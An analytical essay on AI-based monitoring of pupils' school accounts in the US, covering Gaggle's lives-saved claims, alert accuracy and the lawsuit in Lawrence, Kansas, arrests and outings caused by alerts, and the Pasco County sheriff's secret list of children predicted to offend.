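Gaggle says it helped save 1,088 pupils' lives in 2024–25. The count began informally. Yoegel (2017) wrote in *Saving Students' Lives* that staff had started keeping track the previous summer and had prevented 122 suicides so far that school year. Railton later explained that Gaggle counts a life as saved if the district reports that it was or if the pupil's message contained "a clear and definitive plan".

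The second condition is the weak one because it assumes that every pupil who writes down a definite plan would have died without the alert. Many such pupils never make an attempt, others tell somebody or change their minds, and the great majority of teenagers who do attempt suicide survive.

The total is also too large to be believable, because it exceeds the number of suicides expected among Gaggle's pupils with no monitoring at all. Gaggle's letter to the senators put suicides among Americans aged 12 to 24 at more than 6,000 a year before the pandemic, or about 11 per 100,000. At that rate, about 660 of Gaggle's 6 million pupils would die by suicide each year. The real number would be lower, because schoolchildren die by suicide less often than people in their early twenties.

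A more realistic reading is that Gaggle sometimes interrupts an attempt. Judging by SAMHSA's survey, far fewer than one in 100 teenage suicide attempts are fatal. If alerts stopped 1,088 attempts of average danger, they would prevent fewer than 11 deaths. Pupils with a definite plan are probably in more danger than average, so the true figure could be several times higher. Stopping an attempt also matters a great deal even when the child would have survived it.

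The yearly totals are also a poor measure of performance. Gaggle claimed 1,408 lives saved in 2020–21, when it made 20,085 emergency calls. In 2024–25 it made a third more calls but claimed 23 percent fewer lives saved. Fewer pupils may have written down plans, or fewer districts may have reported back. In 2023 Securly's homepage displayed a count of 2,076 lives saved, but Maass and colleagues found no explanation or data to support it.

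### Does monitoring prevent harm?

Some individual cases are persuasive. In Gaggle's letter, Chris Taylor, principal of Keene High School, describes receiving an alert one Friday evening about a girl at risk of suicide. The district's computer system was down, so he rushed to the school with the assistant principal and the chief of police to find her parents' phone number on paper. They reached her mother, who found the girl just as she was about to take an overdose. The mother had not known how much her daughter was struggling. Gaggle chose this story, but the alert does seem to have made a difference.

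Other staff describe less dramatic benefits. The counsellor in Vancouver said that families often don't know about a problem and that an alert can lead to help. Susan Enfield, a former superintendent of the Highline district near Seattle, told Bryan and Lurye about a middle-school pupil, possibly a victim of trafficking, who asked for help by writing messages knowing that Gaggle would pass them to staff. Some parents quoted in Gaggle's letter said it gave them peace of mind. Dacia Foster, Bryn's mother, had mixed feelings. She said she would be upset if her daughter's private information got out, but "I would like to avoid a school shooting or suicide."

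When the public schools in Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle in 2021, most staff found it helpful. Then an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. A teacher who did not know about the trial had also promised a pupil confidentiality, and Gaggle passed on what the pupil wrote. The board voted to drop the software in 2023.

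In Owasso, Oklahoma, the district received almost 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, 168 of them for harassment. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Those families had told the school directly, so it is not clear that more information from software would have helped.

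Stories like these don't show whether the software does more good than harm overall. A 2023 RAND report, later republished in RAND's own journal as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), reviewed the research and found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The researchers also interviewed school staff, parents and advocates. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, they concluded that monitoring could be one useful way to prevent suicide, though interviewees worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy.

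The evidence hasn't improved much since. O'Daffer and colleagues still described a lack of research in July 2025. PubMed, the main index of medical studies, appears to list no later study that measures whether monitoring reduces suicide attempts, deaths or violence, though it might not list a study published in an education or economics journal. Mollenkamp reported in *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (October 2025) that companies were still relying on internal data about their alerts.

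School officials told Bryan and Lurye that they believe the software has saved lives but don't track its effectiveness. Counting suicides alone would not be enough to measure it. At 11 suicides per 100,000 a year, a district the size of Vancouver would expect two or three at most, so the number could halve or double by chance. Even in a trial that gave the software to 3 million pupils and withheld it from 3 million similar ones, it would be hard to detect a 10 percent fall in suicides within a year.

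Researchers could learn more from hospital visits for self-harm, which are far more common. Districts adopted Gaggle at different times, and the company knows the dates. A state health department could compare hospital visits among teenagers in districts that had just started using it with those in similar districts that had not yet started. The comparison would also reflect the harms of monitoring, such as pupils no longer searching for help because somebody is reading their searches.

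A single district could find out much more easily how often its alerts are right. The Vancouver counsellor received three or four alerts a month. After each one, she could note whether the pupil had been in danger, whether an adult already knew, and what the school did next. A school board would learn more about precision from a year of such notes by every counsellor in its district than from anything the companies have published.

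## Lawrence, Kansas, and the evidence on students' speech, discipline and privacy

Unlike in Vancouver, staff in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district recorded whether each alert had identified a real concern, and the results were released through public records requests. Pupils are also suing the district in federal court over the software, so both sides have had to set out their arguments.

The school board voted unanimously in August 2023 to buy Gaggle for three years, at a cost of more than $162,000, according to Mollenkamp. The district switched the software on in November and emailed pupils and parents about it in December.

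### What got "Gaggled"

In The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025), Opal Morris recalls that security guards pulled her out of class at Lawrence High School in 2024. Administrators suspected several art, photography and journalism pupils of uploading child pornography. Morris told them she had recently uploaded a photography portfolio, and they sent her back to class. Later she found that one photo, of two girls in tank tops, had disappeared from her school account.

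The Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the pictures had disappeared automatically from pupils' Google Drives, and that pupils with backups on their own devices showed it was a false alarm. A pupil without a backup could not have shown this. According to the lawsuit, the school did not discipline any of the pupils it called in that day. The artists got their files back after months of complaints, and the district says it later adjusted the settings.

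Other flags took less time to clear up. One girl had written "I wanted to kill" about a fly in an email to her grandmother. Another pupil had written "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs. Former editors of the student newspaper say in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved* that some office visits were over things like a PDF of *Romeo and Juliet*.

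Gaggle could also scan more files than administrators understood. They told the editors that it did not monitor files on teachers' accounts, but it could scan any file that a pupil's account had edited, whoever owned it. Natasha Torkzaban, one of the editors, triggered a flag by editing a friend's college essay, which was stored in the friend's personal Google account and contained the words "mental health".

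In the most serious failure, Gaggle held back a pupil's email to a teacher that contained the word "suicide". The email went to a Gaggle reviewer, who passed it to the school administration, and nobody told the pupil. If the pupil was waiting for an answer from a trusted adult, silence may have been the worst possible response. In a case with less at stake, Suzana Kennedy, another former editor, asked the school for its record of alerts, and Gaggle blocked the school's reply.

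### Two-thirds of the alerts were nothing

In the ten months from November 2023 to September 2024, Gaggle sent the Lawrence school district more than 1,200 alerts. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them, about 800, to be "nonissues", including more than 200 that came from homework. The officials reported 18 incidents to the police.

By this count, about one in three alerts pointed to an actual "issue". This figure is far more reliable than any Gaggle has published, because it comes from people who could ask the pupil. The district also had no reason to make its own purchase look bad. However, the bar for an "issue" was low. Staff sometimes dealt with an alert by telling a pupil off for their choice of words, and swearing in an email doesn't mean a pupil is in danger.

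At a board meeting in July 2024, the superintendent, Anthony Lewis, said the software had flagged 260,000 items, the district had acted on 1,000, and 28 were "possible student situations", Gaggle's most urgent category. Precision was about 33 percent if an alert counts as correct when it concerns something worth raising with a pupil, and under 3 percent by the stricter test that it must concern an emergency.

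A genuine warning can also be recorded as a nonissue, because a frightened 14-year-old who has to explain herself to an assistant principal may well say it was a joke.

The 28 imminent threats are serious, and come to nearly one a week. Lewis said that the software had helped staff save lives, and the benefit of finding even a few pupils in real danger is hard to weigh against a deleted photo. But the counts are uncertain. In April 2024, a district spokeswoman had put the number of imminent threats at 31. A running total cannot fall from 31 to 28 in three months, so the two officials were probably counting different things.

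It is not known how many pupils the software has missed. The student editors wrote test messages about self-harm and found that it failed to detect some of them. Torkzaban's co-editor Jack Tell says that administrators then told the editors to stop testing.

### The journalists' exemption

The editors had a particular reason to object, because they kept interview notes in their school accounts, sometimes about the staff who could now read them. *SPLC Letter to LHS Budget* (2024), from the Student Press Law Center, which gives legal help to student journalists, reports the editors' worry that people would refuse to talk even off the record. Kansas has a shield law protecting reporters' confidential sources and a separate law against censoring student newspapers.

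The district answered that Gaggle protected pupils' mental health, that the district might be legally liable if it stopped monitoring the journalists, and that pupils had consented by signing the school device policy. The consent argument is weak because pupils have to sign the policy to get a device.

In The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024), the editors said the district's mental health coordinator told them at a March meeting that they were putting press rights above their classmates' mental health. A Gaggle spokeswoman similarly argued that pupils have to be alive to express themselves. Hundreds of pupils and staff wore black armbands in support of the editors, a reference to *Tinker v. Des Moines*, the Supreme Court case in which pupils won the right to protest against the Vietnam War at school.

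In April the district gave in and removed Gaggle from about 160 devices that journalism pupils used. On the last day of term, an administrator handed Torkzaban a paper she had written in her first year of high school and told her it had been "Gaggled".

The pupils now allege that the district never honoured the exemption. This may have been an honest mistake. The district may have removed Gaggle from a laptop, which might not have stopped it scanning the user's documents because it scans accounts. Alternatively, an old alert may have turned up late. A trial may settle the question.

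The district kept monitoring everyone else. Its lawyers rejected a demand from the pupils' lawyer to stop, according to The Budget (2025), the Lawrence High newspaper, and on 8 July 2024 the board voted six to one to renew the contract for a year at $53,000. The dissenter, Carole Cadue-Blackwood, was worried about young artists. Lewis compared the software to a drug-sniffing dog going through lockers, according to The Budget (2024). Gaggle is more intrusive than that. US courts have been lenient about sniffer dogs because a sniff reveals only whether contraband is there, whereas Gaggle's reviewers read the essay.

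### The lawsuit and the change of vendor

Nine current and former pupils sued the district in August 2025, accusing it in their complaint of "drag-net searches and seizures" (quoted in Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, 2025). They argue that the district violated the First Amendment by removing lawful work, interfering with the student press and making pupils afraid to write. They also argue that it violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, by searching every pupil's files without suspecting them of wrongdoing.

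The first dispute was over the student newspaper, which the pupils' lawyers said the principal, Quentin Rials, had banned from covering the suit. The district withdrew the ban, and Rials later declared that the journalists faced no restrictions. Judge Kathryn Vratil refused an emergency order because the ban was no longer in place, but reminded the district that Kansas law protects the teachers who advise student newspapers (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, *Memorandum and Order*, 2025).

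In late October the district asked Vratil to dismiss the claims because it had stopped using Gaggle. Reporters found that it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product, which the district had not mentioned in its request. The board had not voted on the change. Jeanice Swift, who succeeded Lewis as superintendent, told Smith that it would save about $35,000 a year (*School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*). The district admits that ManagedMethods can track browsing. The Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* summarises a memo in which the district says it uses the software only on pupils' Google documents, email and files.

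Vratil was not persuaded. She wrote in an April 2026 ruling that, apart from the change of vendor, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior" (The Lawrence Times, *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). The First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district therefore continue. She removed the school board and two administrators from the case, and dismissed the claims of pupils who had already graduated because the district no longer monitors them. This makes it harder to challenge a school in court, since pupils can graduate before their case is decided. This suit will be 17 months old when the trial opens, and high school lasts only four years.

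The students' clearest win so far concerns public records. The student newspapers had asked for records of the switch under the Kansas Open Records Act, and the district took months to answer and wanted almost $13,000 to process the requests. Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith, and in July 2026 she ordered it to pay $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, as Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026) reports. The district seems to have paid Gaggle for only two of the three years, so the records dispute probably cost it more than the software did. A jury will consider whether the monitoring is constitutional in a trial that starts on 4 January 2027 and that the court expects to last eight to ten days, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay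 attorney fees to students*.

### How strong is the district's defence?

The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* describes a court filing in which the district set out its case. The district's best argument is that pupils have no reasonable expectation of privacy in files on a platform the school owns. Its policy warns them of this, and many employers read work email on the same basis. The pupils can reply that employees may resign or write their private thoughts elsewhere, while pupils have to attend school and some have no other computer.

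The other arguments look weaker.

- The district says that the material Gaggle flagged was not protected speech because it could involve obscenity, child pornography or threats. Its own staff judged about 800 of the alerts to be nonissues.
- It says that the software only quarantined files temporarily. Morris and her classmates waited months, and the email to the teacher never arrived.
- It says that pupils could have used Microsoft 365, which the school provides and does not monitor. Yet when a father asked to opt his son out of Gaggle, officials told him that this was not possible, according to the pupils' filing in The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*. If pupils really were free to write somewhere unmonitored, it is also hard to see how Gaggle could be vital to their safety.
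- It says that the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 permits the monitoring and perhaps requires it. The Act does make schools that take certain federal funds monitor what minors do online. It also contains a disclaimer that it does not require anyone to track the internet use of an identifiable child.

The pupils' claims about seized work look stronger than their claim about scanning. Losing a photo is a concrete harm, and the district has no good reason to keep it. Scanning is a closer question because the Supreme Court lets school staff search pupils on less evidence than the police need and has allowed some searches without any suspicion, such as drug tests for athletes.

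An Arizona case concerns how far a school's authority extends into a pupil's home. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, describes a boy, N. M., who was drafting an email about a bad English grade on a school Chromebook. He typed several jokes and deleted them. One, which he read aloud to his mother, was about shooting up the school if he didn't get a better mark. He never sent or saved it. The principal phoned his mother within an hour, and the school suspended him. The family sued, and the case, *Merrill v. Marana*, is before a state trial court.

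Dunn, a scholar of constitutional law and education policy, thinks the boy has a strong case. In *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021) the Supreme Court held that schools have only limited authority over what pupils say off campus, where their parents are in charge. But the court also said that schools may still act on some off-campus speech, including threats against teachers and pupils. The better argument for N. M. is that a deleted sentence isn't a threat to anybody, because he had communicated it only to his mother. Dunn adds that the boy did what schools should want by thinking about what he had written and not sending it.

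### Do pupils hold back?

The Lawrence pupils claim a chilling effect, meaning they hold back lawful writing because somebody may be watching. Pupils told the Washington Post that they pause over class presentations and emails to teachers and ask one another, "Will this get Gaggled?" Barbara Tholen, who advised the student newspaper, told the board that pupils had come to see administrators as spies. These accounts are believable, but most come from people who are suing the district or campaigning against its software.

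The best-known national figures come from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington that surveys teachers, parents and high-school pupils. In its 2021 survey, 58 percent of pupils agreed that they do not share their "true thoughts or ideas" because they know somebody is monitoring what they do online. Eighty percent said knowing this made them more careful about what they searched for.

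These answers show that pupils know about the monitoring and that many dislike it, but they are poor evidence of how much it changes what pupils do. The first statement combines a behaviour with its cause, so a pupil who never shares her true thoughts at school may agree with it even if the software makes no difference to her. People also tend to agree with survey statements. The second answer could describe a good outcome, since a pupil who has become more careful may have decided not to look up how to buy a vape, which a district would welcome. But the pupil may instead have decided not to look up whether she has an eating disorder, which ought to alarm the district.

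Behaviour is better evidence than opinion here. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped abruptly after June 2013, when news broke of mass internet surveillance by the US government. This suggests that people avoid lawful reading when they learn they may be watched. But Penney studied the general public, who feared a distant agency. Pupils might react more strongly, because their school can phone their parents within the hour, or less strongly, because many have never had a school account without monitoring.

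Lawrence could use data it already has to test whether pupils hold back when they know they are monitored. The software ran for about a month before the district emailed families about it. If awareness makes pupils hold back, they should have written less about depression, drugs or family trouble in January 2024 than in November 2023, allowing for the time of year. Some pupils knew before the email, which would shrink the difference. Schools that log web searches could make the same comparison using visits to helpline websites.

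Pupils don't hold back altogether, as the Vancouver documents and the Highline pupil's messages to staff show. But Torkzaban noticed a dangerous misunderstanding in Lawrence, where some pupils thought that Gaggle could see everything, including texts on their own phones. When a friend sent them a worrying text, they told no one because they assumed that a teacher had already read it. Gaggle could not see those texts, so it did not alert staff either.

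### Arrests and hospital

The case that turned many people against these tools happened in Tennessee in August 2023 and became widely known when Lurye reported it two years later. A 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School was chatting through her school email account with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that on Thursday they would kill all the Mexicans.

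Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers questioned and strip-searched her, and would not let her parents speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. The school district did not comment, so the details of the arrest come from the family.

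Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the message wrong and stupid, and blamed technology that picks out words regardless of context. But adults could read the rest of the conversation at every later stage, and they still treated the girl as a threat. Tennessee had just passed a law that requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time to ask what a child meant. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school should have treated the message as a "teachable moment". He has a point about the school, but a company that sells alerts to schools in Tennessee should know the state's law.

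The speed of the response makes this worse. Alexa Manganiotis, a 16-year-old at an arts school in West Palm Beach, Florida, learned while reporting for her school newspaper that two pupils had typed something threatening about a teacher and deleted it. A rival product, Lightspeed Alert, caught it, and she said that "they were taken away like five minutes later". Such a fast response would be admirable if the pair had meant the threat, but it left no time to find out first whether they had.

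In CDT's 2022 survey, 44 percent of teachers said that police had contacted at least one pupil at their school because of monitoring software. In Lawrence, staff reported 18 of 1,200 alerts to the police, or 1.5 percent. These figures are compatible. A large school might get a hundred alerts a year, and at Lawrence's rate one or two would reach the police. A teacher there would need to hear about only one of them to answer yes. The survey shows that police contact is widespread among schools, but not that it is common among pupils or follows most alerts.

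In some districts an alert can lead to hospitalisation. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, officers told the school board that the safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Seventy-two of them, about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities hold people for a mental health evaluation if they seem to be a danger to themselves or others. Lawrence received more than twice as many alerts in ten months, so the Polk County programme probably received only the most serious ones.

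Some of those 72 children may be alive because of it. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group, says that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Nobody has published what happened to the 72 afterwards, so a parent in Polk County can't know whether the alerts did more good than harm.

Some arrests over jokes involve no school software. Shahar Pasch, a Florida education lawyer, represented a girl who joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's own software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours, so dropping Gaggle would not have prevented her arrest.

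### Disclosure of sexual orientation

Monitoring can reveal to adults that a pupil is gay or transgender. This happened in Durham, and the leaked documents show that it also happened in Vancouver, Washington (which The Washington Post mistakenly places in British Columbia). CDT found in 2022 that 29 percent of LGBTQ pupils said monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew.

This figure includes pupils who answered yes because it had happened to "someone they knew", though people often repeat it as if nearly a third of LGBTQ pupils had been outed themselves. Suppose that software has outed one in 100 LGBTQ pupils, and that each pupil surveyed has 33 LGBTQ friends and would have heard if any of them had been outed. The chance that none of these 34 people had been outed is 0.99^34, or about 71 percent, so the other 29 percent would answer yes. The true rate could be higher or lower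 than one in 100, because friends hear the same stories and some pupils are guessing at how a secret got out. Even one in 100 would be a lot of children, and some have parents who would throw them out.

Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in 2023, citing "greater acceptance of LGBTQ youth". Those words alone no longer alert staff to a student's sexuality, but if a boy writes that he has been depressed since he came out, the software will flag the depression and staff will also read that he came out.

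### Who is watched most

Pupils who own a computer and a phone can keep their private lives off the school's systems, but those who depend on a school laptop can't. Mollenkamp cites a CDT report which found that school-provided devices tend to track pupils more than personal ones do, so children from poorer families get less privacy. The size of the gap depends on the product. Software that monitors a device keeps working when a pupil takes the laptop home. Software that monitors an account, such as Gaggle, also covers a better-off pupil who logs in on her own computer, though she can choose to log out.

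Exemptions can widen the gap between pupils. In Lawrence, the pupils exempted from monitoring, at least on paper, were those with a newspaper, a supportive teacher and outside lawyers, while the father who simply asked for an exemption was refused.

William Owen, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group in New York, told Mollenkamp that these services flag disabled, neurodivergent and LGBTQ pupils much more often than others, but he gave no figures. His claim is plausible because a pupil who writes about therapy, medication or bullying uses the words the software looks for. The companies have little basis for denying it, since a Senate investigation in 2022 found that four of the largest had taken no steps to find out whether their products were biased. A district could check in an afternoon by matching its alerts to its enrolment records and counting the nonissues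 in each group.

The best-known research on race is about older kinds of surveillance. A 2022 study by Odis Johnson Jr. and Jason Jabbari, sociologists of education, used a federal survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They sorted schools by the number of security measures in use, such as cameras, metal detectors and searches, and compared pupils in high- and low-surveillance schools after weighting the data to make the two groups as alike as possible. Pupils in high-surveillance schools had more suspensions, lower maths scores and lower rates of college attendance. Black pupils were four times as likely to attend a high-surveillance school as a low-surveillance one.

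The difference in exposure is a simple count, and it is the firmest part of the study. The link to suspensions and test scores is harder to interpret as cause and effect, because schools install metal detectors when they have had trouble, and trouble also leads to suspensions and lost learning. Johnson and Jabbari adjusted for disorder and misbehaviour, which answers the simplest version of this objection. But they couldn't adjust for differences the survey didn't measure, such as a shooting in the neighbourhood the year before, or a principal who believes in strict discipline and so buys cameras and suspends more pupils. The study also doesn't show which measures did the damage, if any did.

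The study offers even less evidence about AI that reads pupils' documents and messages, which schools did not have in 2002. Corridor cameras record behaviour such as fights, while monitoring software can read private writing such as diaries. The study's results may still apply if schools that watch pupils more closely, by either method, find more to punish. Researchers could test this by comparing suspensions by race before and after districts bought the software, using the figures the federal government already collects from nearly every public school.

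## The Pasco County list of children predicted to offend

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, north of Tampa, could flag children as likely to offend by combining their school marks and absences with police files and records of abuse at home. The Tampa Bay Times revealed the practice in November 2020. The office said that 420 children were on its list, from middle and high schools with more than 30,000 pupils in total. It had not told the children or their parents.

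The method appears in the Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018), an 82-page handbook that deputies had to read. Intelligence-led policing means concentrating on the people, places and groups that police analysts link to the most crime. The manual includes a passage by the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe about another criminologist, David Farrington, who thought the best signs that a ten-year-old would later be convicted included poverty, antisocial relatives, a broken home, low intelligence and a poor school record. Ratcliffe added that police departments were unlikely to have much of this information, so it was of little use to them. "Fortunately," the manual continues, "these records are available to us."

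### From a report card to a risk label

The sheriff's office built the list from three sources. The school district's Early Warning System tracked marks, attendance and behaviour. The state's child-welfare database held abuse histories, which Florida lets police consult to investigate abuse and find missing children. The office's own files covered arrests, runaways, custody disputes and friendships.

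An analyst matched the pupils on each school's roster to these records and labelled them "on track", "at risk", "off track" or "critical" in 16 categories. Five categories used school records and ten used police files. The last counted how many of seven kinds of childhood trauma a pupil had been through, such as physical abuse or having a household member in prison. These are some of the thresholds:

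| Category | At risk | Off track |
|---|---|---|
| Course marks | One D | One F |
| Grade point average (out of 4) | 2.0 to 2.49 | Below 2.0 |
| Absences in a quarter | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
| Discipline referrals in a quarter | 1 | 2 or more |
| Criminal convictions | 2 to 4 | 5 to 10 |
| Victim of a personal crime | | Once |
| Delinquent friends | | One |
| Custody disputes | 2 | 3 or more |
| Kinds of childhood trauma | 1 to 3 | 4 or 5 |

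A pupil with one conviction was still "on track" for convictions, while a pupil who had been assaulted once was "off track" as a victim. Some thresholds also overlapped. The office treated incidents such as truancy or a curfew warning as a sign of poor parental supervision, and three of them counted as both "on track" and "at risk".

The analyst then removed the pupils who were on track in every category and replaced everyone else's numbers with shading. A school officer could see that a child was rated at risk for attendance, but not that the rating was based on three absences.

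A boy whose only problem on record is a D in Spanish is labelled at risk for course marks. The overall school label matches the worst of the five school categories, so he is also labelled at risk for school as a whole and stays on the spreadsheet.

A 14-year-old girl who has never broken a rule can be labelled "at risk" overall for school, police records and trauma through no fault of her own. She is at risk for attendance if she misses three days in one quarter with flu. She is off track as a victim if a stranger assaults her on the way home, and off track for having a delinquent friend if police once arrested her best friend for shoplifting. She is at risk for trauma if her father, who lived with her, is in prison.

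The manual gives no rule for getting from this spreadsheet to the final list. The office must have taken another step, because far more than 420 pupils in 30,000 get a D or miss three days in a quarter. In a statement published in ABC Action News' *Pasco PTA looking for answers on database that labels students* (2020), the office said it had cross-referenced more than 20,000 pupils in the Early Warning System with its own files to arrive at about 420. So although a D was enough for an "at risk" label, as the Times reported, it probably wasn't enough on its own to put a pupil on the list.

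The office also said that "a majority" of the 420 had documented criminal histories. That could mean as few as 211 children, which would leave 209 with none.

### Did the list predict anything?

The office called its criteria "grounded on empirically-based research". For childhood trauma it relied on a 2015 study by Bryanna Fox and colleagues, who found that each additional kind of trauma raised a young person's risk of becoming a serious, violent and chronic offender. But the study compared one-time offenders with persistent ones, all of whom had already entered Florida's juvenile justice system, so it can't show how likely an abused child with no arrests is to start offending.

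David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cites, told the Times that childhood trauma is only very weakly linked to crime, and that forecasting what one particular child will do from such a link "flies in the face of the science". He expected the method to produce a large pool of children, most of whom would never get into serious trouble.

The office's own figures also suggest that most listed children did not become "prolific offenders", its name for the people it ranked highest in a separate programme based on arrests. The school list was meant to prevent that outcome. *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), the first part of the Times investigation, counted almost 1,000 prolific offenders in five years, about one in ten of them teenagers. Even if all 100 or so teenagers had been on the school list, they would make up less than a quarter of its 420 children. Some listed children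 may have become prolific offenders later, as adults, or avoided it because an officer helped them. But the comparison makes the list look more accurate than it was, because it sets five years of offenders against a single year's list.

The office does not appear to have published any test of the list's accuracy. Developers of dropout models, which use similar school records, compare their predictions with what happened to earlier pupils. The sheriff could have done the same, because his office had been identifying at-risk children since at least 2011 and held the county's arrest records. An analyst could have taken an early list, found unlisted pupils with similar arrest histories, and counted how many in each group police later arrested. If the numbers were close, the marks and abuse records would have added nothing to what the police already knew. A higher number among the listed children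 would have been harder to interpret, because officers were watching them more closely.

### Who knew, and what school officers did

School Superintendent Kurt Browning told the Times he had not known that the sheriff used school data to identify possible future criminals. Neither had the principals of two high schools. The state's child-welfare department did not answer when reporters asked whether it knew.

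But the school board had signed contracts that mentioned the programme. The most detailed account of them is *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program*, published by Student Privacy Compass, a website run by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The sheriff's office said it had shared data with the district for 20 years, and the board appears to have first agreed to an "intelligence-led policing" framework in 2018. The contract described the purpose as finding pupils "in need of services", so a board member who read it would not have learned about a list of potential offenders. The sheriff's manual, however, describes the list as a collaboration with the board. Either the office overstated the board's role or somebody in the district knew more than the superintendent did.

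The district paid the sheriff $2.3 million a year for 32 school resource officers, who were deputies stationed in its middle and high schools. The manual required them to review the list, monitor police records for anything involving the pupils on it, and match those pupils with support. They also had to plan home visits to the most at-risk pupils, partly to "identify additional risk factors for offending".

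Officers combined help with police work from early on, and a child talking to a friendly officer had no way of knowing which one the conversation was. In the summer of 2011, according to news reports cited by the Times, officers visited hundreds of homes, where they offered families support but also questioned children about local crimes and arrested some who had broken probation or curfew orders. Years later, one officer's performance review praised him for filing nearly two dozen "field interview reports" after dealing with at-risk children.

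Nobody has measured how the list affected the children, who did not know they were on it. Bacardi Jackson, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, warned of a "circular effect" similar to the one Ray and Boitey describe. According to federal data, Black pupils and pupils with disabilities in Pasco schools were twice as likely as other pupils to be suspended or referred to police. Because discipline referrals were used to assign the labels, any unfairness in the referrals would have affected the list.

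### The sheriff's defence

Sheriff Chris Nocco declined to be interviewed. His office told the Times in writing that the list only helped school officers offer "mentorship" and "resources". When reporters asked for examples, it mentioned a programme that took children fishing and another that gave clothes to those in need. It added that only the school officers and one analyst could see the list.

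The office also denied that the list was about future criminals. A spokesperson says in the Washington Examiner's *Florida sheriff keeps 'secret list' of potentially criminal students* that it was "not a list of those who may become prolific offenders" and that it covered risks such as truancy, self-harm and substance abuse. The manual describes the aim as identifying "juveniles who are at-risk of becoming prolific offenders". The Times found similar wording in five places and no mention of the other risks, and the office could not produce any document that told school officers to read the list differently. Some officers may well have treated it as a list of children to help, but their written instructions were about crime.

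In its most emotive argument, the office cited the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, where a former pupil killed 17 people, and said that the state commission set up afterwards had made data sharing mandatory. This can't explain how the practice began, because the office was already identifying at-risk children seven years before the shooting. Student Privacy Compass adds that the commission strongly supported sharing, but that the legal flexibility it described was for specific threats, which would not include a D in Spanish.

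The office's one complaint worth considering was that the Times had interviewed a "Dr. Fox", who disputed the newspaper's findings, and then left her out. She was apparently the researcher behind the 2015 study. Her objections would have been worth printing, but the study still would not show that the list worked.

### Student records and the federal inquiry

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a federal law, lets school officials see pupils' records without a parent's consent but generally requires consent before a school gives them to outsiders. A school may count its resident police officer as a school official, but that officer can't normally pass the records to the rest of the police force. Exceptions include court orders and emergencies in which the school can explain a significant threat.

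When reporters told Browning about the list, he said he wasn't troubled, because the agreement required the sheriff to use the data "for official law enforcement purposes". But FERPA restricts that use most. LeRoy Rooker, who oversaw student privacy at the federal Department of Education for more than two decades, told the Times, "You can't just give every student's record out." Student Privacy Compass concluded that the sharing violated both FERPA and the district's own contract. The sheriff's office said its access was lawful and that its officers had annual training on the law.

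In January 2021 Robert Scott, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the House education committee, asked the Department of Education to investigate. He wrote that the practice went against "the letter and the spirit" of the law, in a letter quoted in Center for Health Journalism's *Congressman urges probe of Pasco school data program*. The department had opened an inquiry into the district by 21 April, according to *Department of Education Investigating School District's Disclosure of Personal Data* (2021), a notice from the privacy group EPIC.

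The district acted before the result came. On 4 May, the school board and the sheriff agreed that school officers would lose access to student data, including the Early Warning System (Associated Press, 2021). This cut off the sheriff's main source of data on marks and absences, but a sheriff's analyst on the district's threat-assessment team could still review the student data, and the sheriff's office could still get records in emergencies such as child abductions.

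The sheriff's office announced in spring 2023 that it had ended intelligence-led policing altogether. It is unclear whether it made any more lists of pupils in the two years before that, using only police and child-welfare records.

### The home visits were a separate programme

The best-known lawsuit against the sheriff was about the prolific offender programme, which did not use school marks. To qualify, a person of any age needed at least two arrests for certain offences, such as burglary or robbery. Analysts then scored these people on their arrests and suspected crimes and picked the top 100. Deputies had to visit each of them at least once a quarter and often went far more frequently. Center for Health Journalism's *Targeted, Part One* reports more than 12,500 checks from September 2015, including at least 21 visits in about five months to the home of a teenager named Rio, who already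 had a probation officer.

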